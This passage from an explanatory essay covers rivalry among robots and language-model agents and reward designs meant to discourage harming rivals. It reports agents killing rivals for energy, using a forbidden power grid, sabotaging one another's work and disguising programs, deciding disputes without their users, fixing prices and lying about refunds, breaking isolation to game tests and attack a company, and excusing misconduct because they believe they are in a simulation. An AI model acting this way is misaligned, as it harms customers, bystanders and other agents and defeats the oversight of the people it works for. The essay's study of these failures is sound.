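In a later talk, *Assault and Batteries* (2009), Vaughan explained that aggression is useful when it makes the robots more valuable to their owners. Someone who owns all the robots loses out when the losing robot is delayed, and so has a reason to want accurate displays. But if the robots belong to two owners, each could gain by setting its robots to signal the highest level every time. Zuluaga notes that if animals bluff in such contests, a rival may challenge them, which can lead to a physical fight.

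### Concealing the food

Robots with competing interests can evolve to hide useful information. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, placed simulated robots in groups of 10 in an arena with a food source and a poison source that looked alike from a distance. A robot gained a point for each unit of time it spent near the food and lost a point for each unit it spent near the poison. Each robot could also emit, without penalty, blue light that the others could see.

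The robots evolved instead of learning during their lifetimes. Each had 33 artificial genes that controlled how it responded to what it sensed. The best-scoring 20% of all 1,000 robots supplied the genes for the next generation, with some random changes. The researchers ran this process for 500 generations and repeated it 20 times.

At first the robots flashed at random. As they got better at finding the food, more of them gathered there, so the area became brighter and other robots could follow the light. This hurt the robots already feeding, because only eight could fit around the food and they sometimes pushed each other away. The information in the light peaked at generation 16 and then fell sharply. After 52 generations, robots were much less likely to emit light near the food than near the poison.

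Mitri and colleagues first made the robots flash at random throughout, which confirmed that even random flashing reveals where the food is. The light remained informative in this version, and the robots became more and more attracted to it. The researchers then let the flashing evolve to test whether competition over the food would change it.

Concealment was never complete. In the last 10 generations, 61.5% of the robots never emitted light near the food, but 11.2% emitted it there more than half the time. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so flashing near the food put a robot at less of a disadvantage. Selection against flashing therefore weakened before it could eliminate the behaviour.

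The pushing is the closest these experiments come to showing one robot harming another for gain, but Mitri and colleagues mention it only as an effect of crowding and don't report that the robots evolved to push. The concealment is better evidence of competitive behaviour, because it appeared when the researchers let the signalling evolve and it benefited the robots that did it. An office robot might do the same by not reporting a free charging point, which would hurt its rivals without causing visible damage.

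### Right of way and mixed fleets

Engineers usually treat a blocked doorway as a control problem. In *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025) survey methods for doorways, corridors and other places where the best paths of two or more robots conflict. Robots there need both safety, meaning they don't collide, and liveness, meaning they keep making progress. Two robots that stop in front of a door and wait forever are safe but don't make progress. Chandra and colleagues explain that robots with the same incentives and information can deadlock like this, or keep dodging back and forth, unless something breaks the symmetry.

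The simplest tie-breaker is a fixed priority, such as always letting delivery robots go before cleaners. But a cleaner halfway through a door may then have to back out for a delivery robot that has just arrived.

*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) proposes a more flexible method for robots whose corridors cross. A central computer collects every robot's position and speed and repeatedly sets how much each one accelerates or brakes. It keeps each robot as close as it can to the speed it would travel at alone, but allows only one at a time into the crossing. The size of the protected area depends on the robots' stopping distance. A robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, and half a metre from 1 metre per second.

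The owner can also say which robot should tend to yield. For two robots, the computer adds this term to the cost it is trying to minimise:

m(q₁₂ − q₂₁)(u₁ − u₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two robots' accelerations, m is the strongest braking (a negative number), and q₁₂ and q₂₁ are the owner's settings. If q₁₂ is smaller than q₂₁, the cost falls when robot 1 accelerates less than robot 2, so robot 1 tends to give way. This is only a preference, so robot 1 can still go first when the situation favours it. Rostomyan and colleagues prove that the robots never deadlock under certain conditions on the settings, and in simulations the method also handled robots that broke down.

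The proof assumes that the robots are identical and that one computer controls them all. Robots from different makers may not share their positions with a competitor's system, let alone accept braking commands from it. Their owners would also have to agree on the q values, and each would probably prefer the other's robots to yield.

Methods without a central computer have a similar weakness. Chandra and colleagues found that these methods make different assumptions about communication, cooperation and what each robot can see. If a robot that keeps right meets one that keeps left head-on, both will move to the same side of the corridor, just as the language models trained on American and Indian traffic rules failed to clear a path for an ambulance. If two robots each learned to go straight while training with different partners that always gave way, they could drive into each other, even if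 each had passed every test in its own maker's building.

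## Do language-model agents attack their rivals?

In experiments, some language-model agents attack their rivals, while others in the same position share what they have or agree to a truce. None of them learned to attack the way the agents in Gathering did. A language model reads a description of its situation, or an instruction from a user, and writes what it will do next. No reward adjusts the model during the test, so its behaviour comes from the text it was trained on and from earlier training on other tasks.

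In Gathering, training reinforced any attack that raised an agent's return. A language model's return doesn't affect its behaviour unless the model infers from the description that an attack would raise it, or the situation resembles one from its training. The two-cleaner calculation may therefore fail to predict what a language model does, since the model may attack when it has little to gain or hold back when an attack would greatly raise its return.

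### Two starving agents

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models on a 30-by-30 grid, modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for food. Each agent has a store of energy and dies when it runs out. Moving uses 2 units, standing still uses 1 and reproducing uses 150, while a food source provides 50. Agents can send messages to others nearby, give them energy, or kill them and take theirs.

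The prompt told the agents that they could die and that they could "attack and kill" other agents, but it didn't give them a goal or tell them to survive. The researchers found similar behaviour with milder wording. In a version with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o often shared energy and occasionally attacked. Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked, but GPT-4.1-mini didn't.

The harshest test placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps, but it could roughly double that by killing the other immediately. Attacking had no stated energy requirement and didn't use up the agent's move. In the two-cleaner calculation, this means the attacker gave up nothing and removed its rival permanently. However, the extra steps were only useful if food might appear later, and none did.

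| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some attackers explained themselves to their victims. One wrote, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." In many other trials, the two agents searched for food together until both died.

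Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many trials they ran, but the percentages and the spread of the results fit six for each model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of its six trials. Six trials are too few to rule out occasional attacks by the other models. A model that attacks in 30% of trials has about a 12% chance of making no attacks in six.

The tested models are also old. The GPT-4o version dates from November 2024, and the newest models date from May 2025. The attack rates are therefore weak evidence of how current systems would behave, though they show that models can respond very differently to the same prompt.

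### What the word "game" changed

For the last column of the table, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o attacked in one trial, down from five. If the sentence had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked as often as before. According to the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, but the paper's text describes the opposite change.

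GPT-4o's aggression mostly disappeared when an extra sentence in the prompt told it that it was only playing a game. Masumori and Ikegami suggest on this basis that the aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, but a simpler explanation is that GPT-4o acted in whatever way suited the kind of story it was reading. People write about starvation and friendly games in very different ways, and a language model has learned from both. The extra sentence changed neither the rules nor the energy at stake, so an agent calculating how to live longer should have attacked just as often.

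Another of their experiments also counts against a single survival instinct. They told agents to fetch treasure from the far side of a poison zone and warned them that stepping on poison would soon kill them. If one instinct explained both results, the models that killed to stay alive should also have avoided the poison. Of the three models that attacked, only GPT-4o avoided it in most trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried on towards the treasure in every trial. Claude 3.5 Haiku went for the treasure in only a third of trials, yet it never attacked and usually gave energy away.

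Scarcity seems to make some language models behave worse. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) tested 11 models in groups of four copies that had to stay powered for 13 turns. The agents could not attack each other. They could draw on a shared battery, give each other power, or tap a forbidden grid that, according to the prompt, supplied hospitals and homes.

Scarcity made nearly half of the models use the forbidden grid substantially more. Some of the others almost never used it, and some used it often even when they had plenty of power. Hardly any agent gave power to another. In the scarcest version, all four agents would have survived if each had taken 2.5 units from the battery. The harm fell on the people who depended on the grid, so the experiment doesn't test rivalry, but the choice of model again mattered as much as the shortage.

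### Three agents with conflicting orders

The starving agents knew about each other and what they could gain by killing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested agents that didn't know they had rivals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the experiment, which was inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use.

Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to each convert the same Python server program into a different programming language, such as Rust, TypeScript or Go. Each copy worked from its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), but the program was on a fourth machine that all three could change. At the start, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

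Nobody told the agents to compete, but they couldn't all succeed. Something similar could happen in the office if one contractor told its robot to stack the chairs in the meeting room and another told its robot to set them out in rows. Each robot would keep undoing the other's work, and might mistake the other's actions for sabotage.

With every model Anthropic tested, the Claude agents soon wrongly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down each other's work. Some disguised their own programs as another agent's.

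An agent's assumption that another is deliberately obstructing it can be self-fulfilling. Once the first agent locks out the other, the victim is facing deliberate obstruction, and any retaliation looks to the first agent like proof that it was right. Agents also have more reason to attack out of fear as the fight goes on, because an agent that keeps working peacefully while another shuts down its programs gets nothing done.

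### Force, passivity and truce

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- Force: one agent locked the others out, for example by removing their access to the shared machine.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents gave up and refused to take part any further.
- Truce: all three agreed on a way to end the conflict, such as standing down.
- Not settled: the agents reached none of these endings within the four hours.

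Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or, in dozens of cases, never settled. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 agents mostly settled within two hours.

The 98% figure measures how the conflicts ended, not how peacefully the agents behaved. In some episodes with the Mythos models, one agent won by locking the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that the ability to resolve conflicts doesn't simply improve with other capabilities, since a more capable model can also use force more quickly. One Mythos Preview agent called removing the others' access "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but still weighed it against an endless fight.

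The agents that made peace usually did so by working out that the others had conflicting instructions. They left messages in shared files and in the notes attached to their code changes, and removed their own harmful programs. Many then asked for a human to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent apologised for a hidden background program it had used, writing, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon."

Agents that agreed to a truce didn't always consult their users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a contest to see which programming language performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost, accepted the result and dropped their assigned task. This was much better than sabotage, but the agents had made a decision that belonged to their users.

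The experiment is good evidence that agents can attack each other without hunger or a competitive score. Their instructions gave them enough reason, as the goal of playing chess did for Omohundro's robot. Anthropic attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to their repeated failure to consider the other agents' goals. Anthropic also asks when an agent with ambiguous orders should stop and defer to a human. Newer models reached more truces, but they differ from older ones in both training and capability, so the results can't separate the effects of the two. Each agent also faced only copies of itself, and a Mythos 5 agent might find it harder to reach a truce with an Opus 4.6 agent that kept attacking.

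Making agents more trusting wouldn't solve the problem. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could detect the lies because they contradicted the other scouts' reports. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The Sonnet models were too slow to suspect the liar, even though Sonnet 4.6 agents had suspected sabotage too readily in the conflict over programming languages.

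### Crowding out and colluding

Agents can also block each other without attacking. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they soon wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

An invented example shows why an agent might do this. If ten agents each send one request a second and the system picks requests at random, each agent gets a tenth of the places. If one agent sends 30 requests a second while the others send one, it gets about 77% of the places. If all ten send 30, each is back to a tenth, but the system now has to handle 300 requests a second instead of ten. The agents don't need to be hostile, or even to know whose jobs are waiting. They are overusing a common-pool resource, as the harvesters did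 in the orchard.

Using copies of one model can make such failures worse, because the copies tend to make the same choice at the same time. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game, 18 of them gave their separate working copies of the code the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and defected simultaneously. Similar agents could in principle cooperate, since each could expect the others to do whatever it did. The agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma didn't do this, and in the end neither did the Claude teams in OpenSocialJax's orchard.

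Agents sometimes cooperate at others' expense. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and competed to sell them, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the standard economic model, sellers undercut each other until the price falls to cost. But when the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. The agents avoided a price war, but their customers would have paid higher prices.

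Agents can also avoid conflict by working separately. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build an online fantasy game. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files, and many of their changes clashed and never reached the finished program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes in, but largely because each agent stuck to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes in. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview groups resemble the programs in Gallego's version of Gathering that divided the map into territories. A lack of clashes may therefore reflect how little agents interact rather than how well they settle disputes.

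### Agents that gave up their own task

Some language-model agents have given up their own chance of success to help others. The best-known cases come from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and intended to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

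Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test, so they worked together to find a way to get a passing score anyway. Some took part in experiments that might give the group useful information but would probably ruin their own attempt, and METR saw several cases in which an agent crashed or ended its own run. Some agents volunteered, while others gave in to pressure from "recruiters", agents whose role was to find others with little budget left and persuade them to take part.

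An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to agree. But the sacrifice was often small, because some agents were nearly out of budget and others had seen an answer and wrongly believed this would disqualify them. One recruiter told an agent in the second group that it would lose nothing and could save hundreds of others.

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing and can end its run to raise the chances of 100 other agents by 1 percentage point each. It would give up 0.02 expected passes, and the others would gain one between them. A purely self-interested agent would refuse, but an agent would agree if it gave each of the others only slightly more than 2% of the weight it gave itself.

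The OpenAI agents' goals were also compatible, unlike those in Anthropic's programming experiment, where one agent's success ruled out another's. A method that fooled the scoring system would have helped every OpenAI agent with an impossible task. METR still found that these agents sometimes came into conflict over shared tools, even though they had developed signals for asking each other to wait or stop.

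i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three possible explanations for the sacrifices from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. Models trained to be agreeable may give in when others keep asking. They may have picked up ideas of solidarity and self-sacrifice from human writing. They may also have trained in groups that earned a reward for shared success. Rubin calls these hypotheses.

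The recruiters' pressure is consistent with the first explanation, and OpenAI's account gives some support to training in groups. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson reports that OpenAI had trained agents to work under another agent's direction. The company believes this was an important reason they deferred to each other.

These cases weaken the claim that language-model agents always put their own task first, but they aren't evidence of general goodwill, since the same agents helped each other cheat and attacked an outside company. It is also hard to tell how common the sacrifices were, because METR's team had six days to study more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

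### What competitive training did to Claude

The clearest evidence that training can make a language model ruthless towards competitors comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business contest run by the AI safety company Andon Labs. As Futurism explains, each agent manages its own vending machine at the same location as the others. The agents order stock, set prices and can message each other, and each tries to end up with as much money as possible.

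Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) summarises a worrying trend in the company's tests of the earlier models Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The models formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. None of these actions disables a rival's vending machine, but cutting off supplies comes close, because a machine without stock can't sell anything.

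According to Anderson, Anthropic traced the misconduct to two kinds of training, one in business skills and one in resisting hostile agents. It left both out when it trained Opus 4.8. Andon Labs found no lying about refunds or other power-seeking by Opus 4.8, but the model still fixed prices, though less often, so Anderson slightly overstates the change in writing that the misconduct disappeared. In one run, the model considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, agreed to fix prices anyway and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they cut their prices.

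Opus 4.8 was also worse at business, losing to Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. It sent fraudulent suppliers about 30 times as much money as Opus 4.7 did and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports a similar trade-off outside the vending contest. The model improved on most measures of alignment but, before Anthropic added its safeguards, was somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to malicious instructions hidden in the material it read. Training a model to recognise cheating may also teach it how to cheat.

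Missing training probably doesn't explain the whole drop in performance. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often. At lower effort it did much better, though still not as well as Opus 4.7.

The comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 is useful evidence about cause, because Anthropic named a suspected source of the behaviour, removed it and saw most of the misconduct stop. It isn't a controlled experiment, since the two models may differ in other ways. A stronger test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the competitive training and one without.

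A model that misbehaves less doesn't necessarily have better motives. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical move, it seemed to be afraid of the consequences, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had often cited ethics. Opus 4.8 was also often aware that it was in a simulation, and it used this to excuse price-fixing, reasoning that no real person would suffer. In the starvation test, however, the word "game" had apparently made GPT-4o less violent. Believing that it is in a test can therefore make a model behave better or worse, so researchers can't apply one standard correction when predicting its behaviour in real use.

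Later models behaved badly again. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5, tested in June, as a step back towards the earlier models' behaviour. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 set a Vending-Bench record while making up supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. These results alone can't show whether the same kind of training caused this behaviour.

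Models other than Claude also behave this way. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so an agent can gain sales by breaking a price agreement, which is the temptation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

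A buyer who compared only final balances would have picked Opus 4.7 over Opus 4.8, even though Opus 4.8 behaved better. The users in Willis and colleagues' simulation came to favour selfish strategies in a similar way.

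## How can rewards be changed so that harming others stops paying?

A designer who sets every robot's reward can remove the incentive to attack by making each reward depend on how the other robots do. In the two-cleaner example, an attacker gains 14 points and its victim loses 26, but the attacker's reward includes only the gain. The designer could instead deduct more than 15 points from a robot for trying to pin a rival, which would remove both greed and fear as reasons to attack. But the robot might then shut its rival in a side room, which the penalty doesn't cover. A reward that includes the rival's results discourages both tactics without the designer having to specify either.

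Changing the reward for scoring can make competing agents cooperate. In Robohub's *How friendly is your AI?*, researchers at the University of Tartu trained two agents to play the video game Pong. When agents earned 1 point for getting the ball past the other, they learned to return fast shots. When they lost 1 point for it instead, so that both players lost a point whenever the ball went out of play, they learned to pass it back and forth indefinitely. Varying the reward between these two values changed the behaviour gradually. The cooperative agents at first avoided every penalty by never serving, so the researchers had to force them to serve.

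### Mixing in the other robot's points

The simplest method gives each robot a mixture of its own points and its rival's:

mixed reward = (1 − w) × own points + w × the other robot's points

If both robots clean, each receives 36 for any weight w. A robot that attacks a peaceful rival receives 50 − 40w, so greed, the incentive to attack a rival that is cleaning, disappears when w is above 0.35. If the rival attacks, a robot receives 10 + 40w by cleaning and 25 by fighting back, so fear, the incentive to attack in case the rival does, disappears when w is above 0.375. When w is 0.5, both robots have the same reward.

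| Weight w | Gain from attacking a peaceful rival | Gain from fighting back | Loss from standing idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 15 | 36 |
| 0.36 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 14.4 |
| 0.4 | −2 | −1 | 12 |
| 0.5 | −6 | −5 | 6 |

Sharing also weakens the incentive to work. If one robot stands still for 12 minutes, the other collects 60 points, and with full sharing the idle robot receives 30 of them. It would have received only 6 more by working.

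A fully shared reward is also harder to learn from, especially in large teams. In a team of 20, the total might rise because one robot found a better route, and a robot that did nothing would receive the same increase. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and they call agents that learn to do little under a shared reward "lazy agents". Hughes and colleagues add that a designer may not have access to everyone's rewards, for example because of privacy.

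Partial sharing can work better than full sharing. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained groups of seven agents, with each agent's reward placing some weight on the average of the others' points and the rest on its own points. Full sharing, which counts every agent's points equally, means a weight of about 0.86 on the others' average. The agents first learned selfish habits, and the researchers then raised this weight in stages. In Commons Harvest, groups collected about 295 apples a game at a weight of 0.67 and 540 at 0.71. In Cleanup, groups improved more gradually and did best at 0.75. At these weights, an agent still counted its own apple at least twice as much as one eaten by any other agent.

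New groups trained at these weights also did better than groups with a fully shared reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that keeping some self-interest makes it easier for agents to learn what their own actions achieve. They trained five groups per setting, so the thresholds are approximate. In Cleanup, one agent spent all its time cleaning and ate no apples. This is fine for a designer who cares about the total reward, but it would matter to that agent's owner if the agents had different owners.

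The minimum weight also depends on who affects whom. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023), it is 0.25 for a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the charging point. It rises to 0.4 in a three-player version where each cooperator helps both of the others. If each player helps only one neighbour, the designer can mix in just that neighbour's points, and the minimum weight returns to 0.25. An office could likewise mix the points of robots that share a corridor and leave out robots on other floors.

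Mixed rewards need an accurate count of each robot's points on a common scale, and a selfish newcomer can exploit robots that use them. At a weight of 0.4, a robot under attack receives a reward of 26 for cleaning and 25 for fighting back, so it keeps cleaning while the newcomer collects 50. At 0.36, the robot would leave a peaceful rival alone but fight an aggressive one. The margin is tiny, though, and two such robots might fight if each expected the other to attack. The designer could set the weight to 0 for robots outside the team, but this would restore the original motive to attack them.

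### Paying each robot for what it adds

A robot's difference reward is the group's total minus what the total would have been without that robot. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) credits the idea to Wolpert and Tumer in 1999.

If both cleaners work, they collect 72 units. Either one alone would have collected 60, so each receives the difference, 12. If one attacks a peaceful rival, the total falls to 60, which the rival would have collected alone, so the attacker's reward falls from 12 to 0. Fighting back also lowers the victim's reward, because it reduces the total from 60 to 50.

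A robot's difference reward is the group's reward minus what the group would have earned without that robot. The robot's choices can't change the amount subtracted, so, as *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) explains, any action that raises its difference reward also raises the group's reward. This is true of a shared reward too, but a difference reward is easier to learn from. If another robot finds a better route, the group's reward rises both with and without this robot, so most of the change cancels out.

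The main difficulty is that nobody observes the total without the robot, so the designer has to estimate it. There are several ways to do this:

- A simulator can replay events without the robot's action, as in the wildfire benchmark.
- A model can learn to predict the group's reward for actions that the robot didn't take.
- COMA, a method from 2018, trains a network called a critic to predict the return from each possible action. It compares the chosen action with the average over all the actions, weighted by how likely the robot is to choose each one. If the critic predicts 72 for cleaning and 60 for attacking, and the robot chooses each half the time, the average is 66. Cleaning then gets a credit of +6 and attacking −6.

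Some methods replace the robot's action with a default action instead of removing the robot. Standing still can be a poor default, because a robot standing in a doorway blocks anyone trying to get through. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) instead picks the default at random from the agent's own past actions.

A difference reward can encourage an attack if the comparison covers too short a time. The wildfire benchmark replays one step at a time, and the learning algorithm then adds up the rewards from later steps. Suppose the cleaners used this method with one-minute steps. A peaceful robot would receive 1 point a minute, or 12 in all, because the pair collects 6 units a minute and its partner alone would have collected 5. An attacker would receive nothing for 2 minutes, then 5 points a minute for 10 minutes, or 50 in all. During those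 10 minutes, each replay starts with the rival already pinned, so removing the attacker would cut that minute's total from 5 to 0. COMA avoids this problem if its critic is accurate, because it compares everything that follows from the decision to attack.

### Difference rewards for real robots

Robots in a building can't replay events, and often don't know how much the others have done. Douchan, Wolf and Kaminka (2019), in *Swarms Can be Rational*, derived a difference reward that each robot can estimate from its own measurements. A robot spends some time A avoiding a collision and then works freely for some time P until the next one. It tries to keep this figure low:

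overhead = (A + extra avoidance time for other robots) / (A + P)

The robot can't measure how much time the others lose, so it estimates the loss by multiplying the number of robots it has affected by the lowest average avoidance time among its own manoeuvres. Suppose a quick manoeuvre takes 2 seconds and leaves 18 seconds of free work, but makes two other robots swerve. A slower one takes 5 seconds, leaves 15 and disturbs nobody. If the robot counts only its own time, it prefers the quick manoeuvre, because it spends 2/20 = 0.10 of its time on avoidance, compared with 5/20 = 0.25 for the slower one. Including the estimated loss raises the quick manoeuvre's score to (2 + 2 × 2) / 20 = 0.30, so the robot prefers the slower one.

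Douchan and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, robots using the exact version settle on a combination of choices where no robot could improve the group's result by changing only its own choice. They tested the estimates on groups of four and eight small robots that collected pucks for an hour, and the robots did better than with the researchers' earlier learning method. In a simulated warehouse, a difference reward based on delivered items beat both a fully shared reward and a selfish one, on average over more than 100 runs each. Rewards based on time did better still, but one of them left out the effect on other robots, so the improvement didn't come only from taking others into account.

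The theory assumes that a robot's past choices don't affect later collisions. That wouldn't be true if a robot could pin a rival for 10 minutes, which the estimate would count as a brief swerve. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026), which discusses later rewards of this type, notes that the difference-reward versions have a guarantee that the self-interested versions lack.

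Difference rewards may also fail to protect a robot that adds nothing to the total. With only 5 units of dirt a minute, either cleaner could collect them all alone, so a robot receives 0 whether it cleans or pins its rival. A fully shared reward doesn't penalise pinning either, because the total stays the same.

The designer must also decide whether to count the dirt a newcomer collects toward the team's total. If it counts, a robot has no reason to fight back when the newcomer attacks, because fighting lowers the total. If it doesn't, and the team has only one robot, the total is just that robot's points, so the robot again gains by attacking the newcomer.

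### Penalties for inequality

Inequity aversion takes account of how the agents divide the points, which a total leaves out. Hughes and colleagues adapted a formula from economics in which an agent loses reward both for earning less than others and for earning more:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own points, rⱼ is another agent's, and N is the number of agents. The paper describes the α penalty as a simple model of envy and the β penalty as a simple model of guilt.

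An attacking cleaner finishes 40 points ahead of its victim, so it receives 50 − 40β, and greed disappears when β is above 0.35. Guilt can also protect a robot that adds nothing to the total. With 5 units of dirt a minute, peaceful robots receive 30 each, and an attacker receives less than 30 if β is above 0.5. Envy makes fighting more attractive. With α at 1 and β at 0, a robot that keeps cleaning under attack receives 10 − 40 = −30. If it fights back, it has an even chance of winning and receiving 50 or losing and receiving 0 − 50 = −50, which averages 0. Fighting back therefore gains it 30, compared with 15 without envy.

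Agents rarely earn points at exactly the same moment, so comparing their rewards step by step would be misleading. Hughes and colleagues instead compare running scores that fade with time:

score now = γλ × previous score + points now

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is another number that controls the fading. Each agent sees everyone's running score, so it can receive the penalty soon after it pulls ahead. When the researchers delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared.

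Guilt worked best in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned a lot of waste, and the group earned a large total reward. An agent could quickly reduce its penalty for being ahead by cleaning, since this made apples for the others. Envy didn't help, because punishing a free-rider doesn't show it that cleaning is worthwhile.

Envy worked better in Commons Harvest, where agents could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points. Even one envious agent among five could keep the apples from running out by fining agents that picked too many, but the group lost a huge number of points to these fines. Guilt brought only a small improvement.

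An envious reward can also lead an agent to harm others even when it gains nothing. In a smaller test, two agents had separate rooms of apples, one with twice as many as the other. The agent with fewer apples could press a button that destroyed the other agent's uneaten apples. Envious agents pressed it, although this brought them no apples. A slow cleaner with an envious reward might pin a faster one for the same reason.

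Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", because cooperation in Cleanup required nearly everyone to be guilty. A selfish newcomer could eat apples while the guilty agents cleaned. One remedy is to add an agent that punishes others, but this works better against overpicking than against free-riding, and fines are wasteful. The punishing agent also needs accurate scores, so a newcomer that hid its earnings could avoid causing the envy that prompts punishment.

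### Choosing a target share

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how people prefer to divide gains between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a reward by expressing each division as an angle:

angle = arctan(average points of the others / own points)

reward = own points − k × |target angle − angle|

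The angle is 0° if the agent earns everything, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if they earn everything. The designer chooses a target angle for each agent, and k sets the size of the penalty for missing it. Two peaceful cleaners are both at 45°, while an attacker ends up at about 11°. If an agent's target is 45°, attacking a peaceful rival no longer increases its reward once k is above about 0.42 points per degree.

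McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Commons Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average.

| Target angles | HarvestPatch: group return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: group return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
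| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations of pure altruists earned a lot, but most of the points went to a few agents. An altruist meets its target only when others eat the apples, so most agents did the work while a few specialised in eating. In the varied population, agents with higher targets cleaned more and were more likely to go to the river while apples were still available.

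McKee and colleagues have fairly weak evidence for their claim that the variety of targets caused much of the improvement. They never trained a population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so the lower average could explain why the varied group beat pure altruists in Cleanup. They compared varied and identical targets only at an average of 45°, where variety raised the return from 666 to 764 in HarvestPatch and from 1 to only 6 in Cleanup.

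Pure altruists would also be easy for a selfish newcomer to exploit, since they would leave it the apples. A target angle below 90° limits this, because an agent that falls too far behind the others has passed its target and receives more reward if it takes a larger share.

### Fair objectives

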